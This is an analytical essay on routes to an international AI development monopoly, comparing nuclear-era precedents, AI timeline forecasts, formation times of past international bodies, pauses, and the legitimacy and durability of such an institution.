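Countries with nuclear weapons later offered the rest of the world a bargain closer to the one an AI leader might propose. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower suggested that governments contribute uranium to an international agency for peaceful use. The IAEA grew out of this proposal but never became an important uranium bank. Instead, the United States supplied research reactors and fuel directly to dozens of countries in return for promises of peaceful use. IAEA inspectors gradually took over much of the work of checking that countries kept these promises.

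The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this into a general exchange. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep theirs. The other countries that joined agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, accepted inspections and received a right to civilian nuclear technology. All members promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty, which nearly every country has joined, took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

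The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best evidence that weaker countries will accept an unequal arrangement for a long time. The nuclear powers' main promise, to work towards disarmament, was vague, and the United States and Russia still have thousands of warheads each. But the treaty probably lasted partly because it protected members from one another. Many had no plans for a bomb and mostly worried about a neighbour getting one. Others, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection. The treaty also had two rival sponsors, so a country threatened by one superpower could look to the other. If a single country had a decisive lead in AI, other countries would mainly fear that country and would have no rival power to turn to.

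India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. A country leading in AI could limit the risk that others misuse shared technology by letting them use its models remotely without giving them the weights, though it could then cut off their access at any time.

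Ukraine's experience is a clear warning about relying on pledges. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Ukraine had never had full control of the weapons, so it may not have had a much better option, but other governments would remember the case if the country leading in AI asked them to disarm in exchange for a promise.

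### Sabotage before the lead is decisive

A rival may act before the leader is strong enough to dictate terms. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect a country that tried to dominate through AI to suffer cyberattacks on its training runs and, if these failed, strikes on its data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction.

Delaney breaks the argument into three steps and estimates the chance of each:

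- China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
- China then delays American development by at least six months through sabotage or attacks (about 60 per cent).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Together, these estimates give about a 25 per cent chance that this kind of deterrence slows AI by six months or more. They also imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one person's guesses, but they suggest that the period before a decisive lead could be at least as dangerous as the bargain.

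Others doubt that the threat would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that it isn't credible, because neither country could carry out the necessary strikes without nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that rivals may not be able to tell how close a project is to superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects deterrence to slow progress but not stop it for good. It adds that if laboratories became very hard to sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, and the situation would be extremely unstable.

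The threat of sabotage can also help produce a bargain. In Fearon's model, the rival gets an offer of at least 0.1 only because it can still fight. A leading country that feared an attack on its data centres would have a reason to offer guarantees early, and its rival could offer to limit its own programme in return. Such a deal would come before the lead was decisive, when each country could still hurt the other and so would have some power to enforce it.

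### A leader without a reason, or without a decisive lead

Once it was safe from attack, the leader might see no need for a deal. It could forbid other countries to train frontier AI and enforce the ban with its own forces, without giving them a vote. Delaney says it might still hold back because a confrontation would divert resources from rapid economic growth, sacrifice trade and perhaps risk a nuclear strike. These are reasons to leave other countries alone, but they give the leader little reason to share control. It would probably have to want shared control for its own sake, or have made a binding commitment earlier.

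The leading country might also never gain a decisive lead. Delaney does not expect a sharp threshold where a country wins by reaching superintelligence a week early. If rivals stay only months behind, or can steal the leader's models, the gap in ability may remain small. Even a very capable AI might fail to disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons, because the rival can keep its command systems off any network. Dozens of surviving warheads could be enough to deter an attack.

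A leader in that position could still offer others a place in its project, but it would have to persuade them like any other government with something to share. For the lead to become decisive, AI would have to improve faster than rivals could copy or steal the leader's advances. That would leave very little time to design, test and verify the guarantees needed to make the leader's offer believable.

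## How much time each route needs

Each of the four routes has a deadline. A guarantee, for example, comes too late if the leader's advantage is already decisive when it arrives. Four inequalities express these deadlines, where times are in months and *T* is the time from a route's first step until somebody can build a dangerous system.

- A crisis leads to a monopoly in time if *D* + *F* < *T*, where *D* is how long governments take to decide on a common body after the shock and *F* is the formation time.
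- A consortium succeeds if *F* + *E* < *T* + *L*, where *E* is the time it takes to bring in the remaining capable states and *L* is the leader's lead over them. *F* must also be shorter than *T*, because the founders' own companies are in front.
- A national project that stops at the edge of danger and then opens talks needs *N* < *L*, where *N* is the length of the negotiations. Every month by which the talks start earlier gives the negotiators another month.
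- A leader's bargain needs *G* < *R*, where *G* is the time it takes to put a guarantee in place and *R* is the time until rivals expect to lose everything.

*R* is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what rivals believe. In the earlier example from Fearon's model, the leader's chance of winning a war rises from 0.80 to 0.99, and fighting costs each side 0.1. If the chance rises steadily over a year, war is worth nothing to the rival after about six months, when the leader's chance passes 0.90. The rival can then no longer credibly threaten war, so the negotiators have about six months instead of twelve.

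Having enough time doesn't guarantee an agreement. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but the talks on the Baruch Plan failed in less than one.

### Formation times in the historical cases

| Body | Start | Able to act | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Commission (national) | Act of August 1946 | Took over at the end of 1946 | 5 |
| International Energy Agency | Washington conference, February 1974 | First board meeting, November 1974 | 9 |
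| Intelsat | US act, August 1962 | First satellite, April 1965 | 32 |
| Coal and Steel Community | Schuman's announcement, May 1950 | First common market, February 1953 | 33 |
| IAEA | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | Founded, July 1957 | 43 |
| Euratom | Proposal, June 1955 | Supply Agency at work, June 1960 | 60 |
| European Defence Community | Proposal, October 1950 | Never (France rejected it after 46 months) | – |
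| Pandemic Agreement | Start of talks, December 2021 | Not in force in December 2026 | Over 60 |

Intelsat, the Coal and Steel Community and Euratom are the closest precedents for an AI monopoly, because their members put satellites, industries or nuclear fuel under some form of common control. Each took at least 32 months to start working. The International Energy Agency started much faster, but its members kept their own oil industries. A common AI laboratory might be quicker to set up than a satellite system if it could take over existing data centres, but sharing it would be far more sensitive.

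### Forecasts of the time available

The newest forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to AGI, would arrive before 2028.

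These dates have changed considerably in a few months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) covered an easier milestone, the point at which a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, then gave a median of mid-2028, and Eli Lifland gave mid-2030.

The main reason for the change is a report of 5 November by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was about twice as fast as in previous years. They would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 (roughly 2 to the power 0.8). Less than three months earlier, the chance of reaching that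 speed-up by November was below 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

Their methods give dates for the superhuman researcher that range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing promising experiments, gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated point to late 2027, and the speed-ups that employees report point to mid-2028. The full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate for November. Most of this evidence comes from one company, so the agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks.

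Outsiders cannot check the key data, which Anthropic redacted as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The article adds that even most people in the AI safety community expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks. He finds that in OpenAI's data on its own research work, the length of task AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent, but he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

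Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expect AGI later, with a median date of February 2033 as of 4 September, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's August update. The site's long-running question on general AI uses a different test, which also requires the system to be able to assemble a model car, and a system without good robotics could become dangerous earlier. The February 2033 estimate also predates the METR report.

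### How far behind the followers are

In August the AI Futures Project put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones on an index that combines many benchmarks. Scher and colleagues estimated a similar gap of about six months.

If AI now speeds up research only at the leading companies, their lead should grow. A leader that moves twice as fast as its follower for a year extends a 7-month lead to 19 months. This would give a national project more time to negotiate with followers, although the dangerous capability would also arrive sooner. Theft could cancel the gain. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman researcher built in the near future, and maybe the model itself.

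### A shock in July 2027

Suppose an AI accident on 1 July 2027 persuades governments that they need a common developer, and work on all four routes starts that day. The dangerous capability arrives six months later, at the end of 2027, under a fast forecast, or 67 months later, in February 2033, under a slow one. The steps below use the historical times, except for the 18 months to build data centres abroad, which is an assumption.

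| Route | Steps | Finished | Fast forecast | Slow forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 4 months to decide, as after the oil embargo, then 33 to form the body, as for coal and steel | August 2030 | Too late | In time |
| Consortium | 32 months to found, as for Intelsat; China joins 15 years after the start, as it did there | March 2030 without China, July 2042 with it | Too late | Founded in time, but without China |
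| National project | 15 months to legislate and take over, as for atomic energy in 1945–46, then 9 to negotiate, as for the International Energy Agency | July 2029 | Too late | In time |
| Leader's bargain | 18 months to place chips in other countries | January 2029 | Too late | In time, if the leader starts early |

No route finishes in time under the fast forecast, and even the shortest needs three times as long as is available. Some of the methods that Lifland and colleagues use would place the arrival of the superhuman researcher before the shock. Under an intermediate forecast, the outcome depends on the exact timing. Zvi reports that Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher was about 2030 until November. The crisis route would finish five months early if the capability arrived at the end of 2030, but a month late if it arrived in the middle of that year.

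The slow forecast helps some routes more than others. If China remained seven months behind, the consortium would have 42 months after its founding to bring China in or persuade it to stop. A national project gains only if its government uses the extra years to negotiate. If it waited until it was close to danger, nine months of negotiation would still outlast a seven-month lead. The leader's bargain has a similar problem, because a government that doesn't yet expect a decisive lead has little reason to put its chips in another country.

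### Forming the body faster

The Coal and Steel Community took 33 months to open its first market, with 11 spent on negotiation, 15 on ratification and 7 on preparation. Each stage would have to be shortened in a different way.

A draft written beforehand shortens the negotiation. Forethought says it is working out a treaty in detail now because some event might suddenly change political opinion. But much of a negotiation is bargaining over votes and money, which a think tank's draft cannot settle. A draft that several governments had already discussed would save much more time.

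Having fewer founders should also shorten the process, though the plan for a European army failed with only six. Founders can start sooner if they agree on interim terms and settle the hardest questions later, as Intelsat's founders did.

Ratification took the longest, but governments can avoid most of that delay by applying a treaty provisionally, as the International Energy Agency's members did. The best-known case is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which twenty-three countries concluded in October 1947. Eight of them, including the United States, Britain and France, applied it provisionally from 1 January 1948. It was meant to become part of a new International Trade Organization, but the US Congress never approved that body, and the GATT operated provisionally until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

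To take effect quickly, the GATT required governments to apply much of the agreement only as far as their existing laws allowed, and it let any of them leave on 60 days' notice. An AI treaty on the same terms would not stop a training run that national law permitted. Member countries would therefore need to issue emergency orders or pass new laws from the start, and the treaty would need a longer notice period, since a country could do a great deal of training in 60 days.

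In the United States, a president can also avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires by making an executive agreement. Truman's government accepted the GATT this way, using powers over tariffs that Congress had already granted. A president could probably use existing export controls the same way to promise limits on chip supply. An executive agreement would not let the president spend money that Congress had not approved or take over the laboratories, and the next president can reverse it. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement by executive action in 2016 and has since left it twice.

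An existing organization shortens the preparation needed for a new agency, as the OECD did for the International Energy Agency. No equivalent organization for AI includes both the United States and China, but there are already some people who could become inspectors. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. Companies still decide who gets in, so such arrangements are more a source of trained staff than an agency.

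In the July 2027 example, a finished draft would at best cut the crisis route from 37 months to 26, and provisional application alone would cut it to 22. Both together would cut it to 11 months, which is still almost twice the six months in the fast forecast.

### Pauses and who could enforce them

The founders could also try to gain time by slowing development. A pause by one country uses up its lead, so the United States could pause alone for about seven months before Chinese companies caught up. Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop its successor. Over three generations of models, these waits would add six to nine months and use up roughly the whole lead.

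Companies are poorly placed to enforce a longer pause. They risk antitrust suits if they agree on one, and they have no way to punish a company that cheats. OpenAI's pause in August lasted only two weeks. The US government has more power because it can restrict chips and has already made one company withdraw its models within hours. The Chinese government can give orders to its own labs. Each government could police its own companies and check the other's data centres, and together they could deny chips to anyone else who tried to continue.

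Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States and China without global enforcement would last until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. If the two countries agreed on such a halt soon after the shock of July 2027, the time available under the fast forecast would grow from six months to about 30. The crisis route takes 37 months at its historical pace, which would still be too long, but either a finished draft or provisional application would shorten it enough. This assumes that the two governments could agree on a halt in weeks. Washington and Moscow agreed on their plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons 24 days after the gas attack, but that plan disarmed a third country, while a halt would restrict the two governments' own countries.

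MacAskill and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagree about when to use a limited pause. MacAskill wants to save the lead for the intelligence explosion, when he thinks even a few months could be hugely valuable. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop later when it matters most. His case is stronger if governments use the early months to build what a later halt requires, such as a register of chips and a force of inspectors. If they did nothing with the time, the United States would have used up part of its lead without being any better prepared.

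The longest proposed delay comes from the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would use global regulation to postpone superintelligence to 2040, according to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*. That would leave enough time even for a body that took as long to form as Euratom did. But the delay would become harder to enforce each year as training became cheaper.

### Which order saves time

Some steps can run at the same time. In the example, the national project needs 15 months for legislation and takeover, then 9 months for talks with other countries. If both start together, they could finish in 15 months instead of 24.

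The crisis route works best if an alliance has already drafted the agreement. Suppose the nine countries on MacAskill's list had agreed on voting rules, contributions and a list of sites before July 2027. A crisis would then only have to lead them to sign, and they could apply the treaty provisionally while their parliaments debated it. It would also help with enlargement, the slowest part of the consortium route, because an accident that frightened Beijing could make it more willing to join. The preparation might be wasted if the crisis were of an unexpected kind. For instance, an agreement designed for an escaped AI system would be of little use if the crisis were a war over Taiwan.

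An early alliance would also make it easier to believe a bargain the leader offered later. If half of the project's computers were already in allied countries, those countries would have some protection before anyone had a decisive lead. A single national project would have to create that protection at the last moment, when it had the least reason to do so. Chips in Japan or Germany would reassure China less than chips on Chinese territory.

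Lifland and colleagues recommend an industry-wide pause first, then an international agreement. This order suits the fast forecast, under which negotiators would otherwise run out of time. Under the slow forecast, an early pause could expire or lose support years before it was needed, so negotiators might do better to finish the treaty first. Zvi argues that a good plan must work whether or not the decisive events come in 2027. Governments could draft the treaty now and decide who could order a halt without first agreeing on when those events will come, and both steps would help under either forecast.

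## How the founding route affects legitimacy and durability

Most ways to found an AI monopoly faster also mean fewer people agree to it. A small group of founders leaves out most governments, provisional application begins before parliaments have voted, and an American executive agreement avoids the Senate. Such a body might open in time and then fall apart because too few people accept its authority.

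### Two kinds of legitimacy

An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, meaning that it may justifiably make rules and reward or penalise others for how they follow them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. The two can differ, because people can admire an abusive institution or resent a fair one. An AI monopoly would need both, because other countries would have good reason to resist a body that had no right to its power, and would probably also resist one that they wrongly believed had no right to it.

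Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, propose standards for the normative kind. They ask for less than full justice, because people disagree about what justice requires and because nobody can make the world more just without working institutions. Their account comes down to five conditions:

- Democratic governments that respect their citizens' rights go on consenting to the institution.
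- It does not persist in violating basic human rights, such as physical security, freedom from forced labour and the means to survive.
- No feasible alternative would provide much greater benefits.
- Its conduct roughly matches its own rules and goals.
- Outsiders can find out what it does, impose a cost when it fails, and challenge the standards by which others judge it.

Buchanan and Keohane do not make the consent of every government a condition of legitimacy. A dictatorship has no right to rule that it could pass on, and requiring unanimity would give tyrannies a veto. Consent from a weak state may also mean little. In their example, a small trading country has little choice but to join the World Trade Organization. Accountability can also be a misleading sign of legitimacy, since the World Bank has long been accountable, but mostly to its largest donors.

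The second, third and fourth conditions are weighed together, so an institution that fails one of them may still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough. This could help an AI monopoly's claim to legitimacy, because the alternative might be a race that ends in catastrophe. It could also excuse almost anything, since the founders would be the ones describing how bad the alternative was.

Buchanan and Keohane suggest using the fifth condition, openness, as a stand-in for the others, because outsiders can more easily see that an institution is withholding records than prove that it has misbehaved. Openness would be especially hard for an AI monopoly, which would have to keep its model weights and training methods secret. It could still publish its decisions to train, halt or release a model, with the reasons, and let vetted inspectors from non-member countries check what it keeps secret.

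The standards may also be too lenient for this case. Buchanan and Keohane wrote them for institutions that generally don't use force, and contrasted these institutions with states, which claim the right to keep others out of their domain by coercion. An AI monopoly would claim that right over frontier AI, so it seems to need a stronger justification than a trade organisation does.

### Fair procedure and good results

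An institution can earn legitimacy through a fair procedure, such as a vote by those affected, or through good results. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that good results can give an institution some legitimacy even if it is undemocratic and did not come from a free and fair agreement. This matters for AI because no founding route offers a free and fair agreement among all countries.

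Results would be a weak basis for an AI monopoly's legitimacy. People would not see the disaster it prevented, which would be its main benefit, but they would see the closed laboratories and slower progress. It would also need visible benefits, such as new medicines, or a procedure good enough that people trusted it without those benefits.

Researchers use survey experiments to find out whether people care more about an institution's procedures or its results. They describe an international body to a large sample, randomly vary one feature, such as who gets a vote or whether the body reaches its goals, and compare how much confidence each group reports. Because the descriptions are assigned at random, a large enough gap between the groups can be attributed to the feature. With 1,000 people in each group, a gap of more than about 4 percentage points would occur only one time in twenty if the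 feature had no effect. These experiments have generally found that both procedures and results matter, and that people take cues from politicians they trust. But participants only read about a hypothetical organisation, so their answers may not predict how they would react if an international body closed their country's best-known company.

### Why international organisations die

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) covers 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states and a permanent office. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) no longer existed, having lasted 23 years on average. Forty-seven of the 561 (about one in twelve) died within ten years of being founded, and at least one in five died within twenty.

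Successors replaced 61 of the organisations that ended, and 40 merged with others or were absorbed. Members dissolved another 58, and 48 became inactive. A gap of a few months between an organisation and its successor hardly matters for most purposes, but for an AI monopoly it might be enough to restart the race.

*What Kills International Organizations?*, which covers 1815 to 2016, finds that outside shocks such as wars are a leading cause of death among international organisations. Of the 47 that existed on the eve of the First World War, 16 died during the war or in the decade after it. The survivors averaged 14 members, compared with 7 for those that died. Both security organisations died, while 17 of the 19 technical ones survived.

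An AI monopoly would be both a security organisation and a technical one. Over the two centuries studied, security organisations were about 1.8 times as likely as economic ones to end without a successor at any given age, and technical organisations were about half as likely as economic ones. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that security organisations end when a political change removes their reason to exist, whereas countries keep needing common postal rates or units of measurement. A monopoly that also supplied everyday AI services would meet a similar continuing need, which could help it last.

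Organisations with worldwide membership also died less often than regional ones (28 per cent compared with 41 per cent). The study's regression gives much larger gaps, but it treats region and membership rules as separate factors when they nearly always go together, so the raw figures are easier to trust. Organisations with more members also tended to survive more often, though that could be partly because successful organisations attract members.

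Famous institutions are sturdier than the average. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 major ones that have died since 1815.

### Members that leave and bodies that stop working

Losing a member rarely ends an international organisation, according to *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024). The study covers 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died without a successor. An ordinary withdrawal did not significantly raise the risk of death in the following year. About 40 per cent of the states that left eventually returned, and some had left partly to force a renegotiation.

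The departure of a founding member was much more dangerous, multiplying the risk by about five (e^1.66 ≈ 5.3), though anything from 1.4 to 20 would fit the data. The study's most surprising result is that organisations were less likely to die after an economically powerful member left. This is weak evidence that losing a powerful member helps, because the estimate is so extreme that it probably means no organisation in the data died in the year after such an exit.

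The survival record of international organisations is not very reassuring for an AI monopoly. A state that leaves a fisheries commission takes its money and its vote with it. If the United States left an AI monopoly, it might take half of the computers and many of the engineers, and resume the race. The organisation could then be counted as surviving even though it had lost its monopoly.

An organisation can also keep meeting after it has stopped achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 organisations that promote free trade between their members. She estimated how much the members of each would normally trade, given the size of their economies, the distance between them and similar factors. If an organisation still met but its members traded less than that, she called it a zombie. About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent zombies and 10 per cent dead. Trade can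 fall short for reasons outside an organisation's control, so the 38 per cent may be too high.

Gray argues that organisations stay active if they can attract good staff and are free to act, and her data support this. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM put its headquarters in Guyana when the country was fairly prosperous. Guyana later became poor and violent, and a 2012 report on CARICOM found that young professionals stayed only long enough to improve their CVs.

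An AI monopoly would depend even more on its staff. If it were the only frontier developer, no rival could legally hire its researchers for the same work, but many might prefer another career to years of strict security. The monopoly could then become a zombie. Its board would still meet and inspectors would still visit the registered data centres, but the best research would happen elsewhere. In a later policy brief, Gray recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past to tell stagnation from decline. For an AI monopoly, a shrinking lead over the best outside model would probably be a better warning sign.

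### What each route leaves behind

| Route | Who agrees, and why | Who is left out | What holds it together | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | The United States and China, out of fear | Most other states | Shared alarm | The alarm fades |
| Consortium | Nine democracies, to share costs or avoid exclusion | About nine-tenths of humanity | An existing alliance | The United States leaves, or China catches up |
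| National project | The host, then partners it needs | Rivals, and partners when the design is made | The host's need for its partners | A new government, or the end of that need |
| Leader's bargain | The leader by choice, the others to avoid something worse | Everyone but the leader, when the terms are written | The leader's power | Rivals catch up, or the leader no longer needs consent |

A monopoly founded after a disaster would have the clearest claim to be useful, because everyone would just have seen the danger. But consent to it would be shallow, because officials would have signed in a hurry, and people might later say they had agreed to a pause and not to a permanent monopoly. Buchanan and Keohane point out that moral commitment is a steadier basis for support than fear or self-interest, which can vanish when circumstances change. The International Energy Agency outlived the oil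 embargo partly by supplying statistics and forecasts that its members wanted even when oil was cheap. An AI body would similarly need to become useful for something else before people stopped being afraid. If it had only two founders, it would end when either left.

The consortium comes closest to the democratic consent that Buchanan and Keohane ask for, but only among its members. Forethought concedes that the consortium would be less legitimate than a project led by the United Nations. Besides feasibility, one of its defences of leaving most countries out is that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while including all eight billion adds only one or two more. This is a reasonable way to count the variety of moral views in charge, but it doesn't measure consent. The nine founding countries have about 770 million people, and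 avoiding a dictatorship would give the other 91 per cent of humanity no more reason to feel consulted.

The second defence is that worldwide democracy might be less safe. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. The figure was 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project. People were answering about their own country, so the survey does not show what they would want from a world body. Buchanan and Keohane describe the opposite danger, that rich democracies answer to their own voters and may neglect everyone else.

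The consortium's durability would depend heavily on the United States, which would be both a founder and the host of half the computers. Small organisations with limited membership have also been less durable than large ones. An existing alliance can help it get through occasional disputes, but the consortium might not survive a US president who wanted to leave.

If a national project later admits partners, its legislature would have voted for a programme to get ahead of other countries, and many legislators would feel cheated when the government offered to share it. The partners would consent more freely than in a leader's bargain, because the host would need something from them. But that need can end, as the United States' need for British help with the atomic bomb did after 1945. A newly elected government can also treat the sharing as its predecessor's mistake. A treaty approved by the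 legislature would help protect the partnership, but the International Space Station suggests a better protection, because each of its partners owns a part that the others can't easily do without.

Consent would be least voluntary in a leader's bargain, because the leader could make refusing worse than signing. But Buchanan and Keohane also observe that weak states usually have less to fear from powerful states inside an institution than outside it. A government could therefore sensibly accept a weak position in the institution, and its citizens could reasonably consider the arrangement unfair but better than nothing. The bargain would then have to earn its legitimacy through good results and restrained use of power.

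The monopoly might also last only while the leader's advantage stayed within a certain range. If rivals caught up, they could leave and build their own AI. If the advantage kept growing, the commitment problem would be on the leader's side, because little would stop it from rewriting the terms.

### Whether the first terms last

Advocates of early planning often assume that the founders' choices will shape the body permanently, and some cases fit this. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have kept their veto since 1945, and the Council's only enlargement, in 1965, added four elected seats without a veto. In the International Monetary Fund, the American share of votes has fallen considerably over the decades, to about a sixth, but the United States still has a veto because members raised the majority needed for the biggest decisions from 80 to 85 per cent.

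In other cases the organisation survived but its terms changed. The Danube Commission had its own ships, police, courts and income from shipping dues, but after the First World War the victors removed Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey from it. They also moved the Rhine Commission's headquarters from Mannheim to Strasbourg and added France, Belgium, Italy and Britain as members. Intelsat's members reduced American voting power without a war, in the renegotiation that ended in 1973.

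The outcome in these cases seems to depend on whether those who wanted new terms could harm the body if they didn't get them. Intelsat's members owned the ground stations, and the victors of 1918 controlled the rivers. Countries that want a permanent seat on the Security Council have no comparable power over the five permanent members, which must all ratify any change. An early design is therefore likely to become hard to change if its beneficiaries control amendments and don't need the cooperation of those who are unhappy with it.

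In MacAskill's consortium, a country that joined later could not change the treaty without the support of most founders. It might have some leverage while the founders still wanted its chips or its promise not to compete, and much less once the project had AGI.

Forethought would also fix each country's share of the votes. It argues that AI could make very fast population growth possible, including growth in digital citizens, so under one person, one vote the fastest-growing country could take control. One vote per country would also be odd, because about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as many votes per person as the United States. Forethought admits that fixed shares could become badly disproportionate over time. The members could review the shares every ten years and limit how much any country's share could change at once, which would prevent a sudden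 takeover and still allow some correction.

### Deadlines, exits and reserved seats

Founders in a hurry can start with narrow consent and promise to widen it later, because ratification by many parliaments takes months or years. They could still meet other requirements of legitimacy from the first day by publishing their reasons, forbidding abuses and admitting outside inspectors. If they kept putting off the wider agreement they had promised, the body would break its own rules and fail Buchanan and Keohane's fourth condition.

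A review clause obliges members to reconsider the terms by a certain date, while a sunset clause ends the body's powers on that date unless members renew them. If members can't agree, the old terms continue under a review clause, so whoever benefits from them can gain by stalling. A sunset clause instead gives that advantage to anyone who wants the body gone, because its powers lapse without agreement. Buchanan and Keohane mention periodic reaffirmation of treaties as one way to keep consent current, but they don't work out the details.

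Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that only four of 218 defunct international organisations ended because a treaty expired, one of them the European Coal and Steel Community. But most founding treaties have no end date, so this is weak evidence about how risky an end date would be.

An ordinary sunset clause would give governments a date by which to prepare to race again. A safer version might end the founders' privileges but keep the ban on rival training. For instance, the treaty could cut the American share of votes from 52 to 40 per cent if members had not agreed on permanent terms by the deadline. This would give the United States a reason to negotiate without giving anyone the right to train. However, the United States might not obey such a clause after building superintelligence.

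Forethought's interim treaty has a weak point of this kind. Its five-year deadline starts when AGI arrives, and an expert committee decides, if necessary, when that has happened. The draft doesn't list appointments to that committee among the major decisions, so the United States could apparently choose its members alone. The deadline may also be too late. If the first project to build AGI can become a world government, as Forethought fears, five years would give it plenty of time.

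Exit rights make governments more willing to join and give small members some protection, since they can threaten to leave. An AI treaty could let a state leave the organisation, losing its votes and share of the profits at once, but keep it bound by the ban on frontier training for several years. Enforcing the ban against a great power that left would be as hard as enforcing the treaty itself.

Outsiders expect worse terms the longer they wait, and reserving a place for them would address this. The founders could set aside enough votes for China to stop a major decision, and leave those votes uncounted until China joined. China would know what it was being offered and could not accuse the founders of writing the rules against it. But it could also keep its own programme and join later on the same terms. To discourage this, the founders might reduce the offer a little each year, though that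 would look more like a threat.

### When a lasting monopoly is the danger

Durability can also be a danger, because if a few countries founded a monopoly and it lasted, their power could become permanent. A monopoly has no competitors to check it, voters outside the founding states can't remove it, and a merged project already concentrates power inside one country. An international body that could enforce its ban everywhere might be harder to replace than any past empire. This is partly why Forethought wants its arrangement to be openly temporary. It adds that people would design a better permanent one after more thought and with help from advanced AI.

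The usual reply is that a fragile monopoly might be worse than none. If it collapsed, the race would restart with better models, more trained researchers and larger data centres than before. Each former member might hold copies of the technology and know that the others did too.

How durable the monopoly should be depends on how likely it is to collapse and cause a catastrophe, and how likely its founders are to abuse permanent power. Suppose it has a one in five chance of falling apart within twenty years, like the average international organisation, and that a collapse leads to catastrophe half the time. The risk from fragility is then 10 per cent. Someone who considers abuse and catastrophe equally bad should want the body to be as durable as possible if they think the founders are less than 10 per cent likely to abuse permanent power. If they think abuse is more likely, they should accept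 some risk of collapse. The chance that a collapse leads to catastrophe is an invented figure, and the average international organisation is a poor guide to one with this much power.

The founders could make the ban on secret training and the inspection of chips very hard to repeal, but keep the voting shares, the choice of contractor and the host of the data centres easy to change. The body could then change leaders and keep its purpose. This works only if the people in power can't change the rules for removing them, which is harder to guarantee if a few governments wrote those rules in a hurry.
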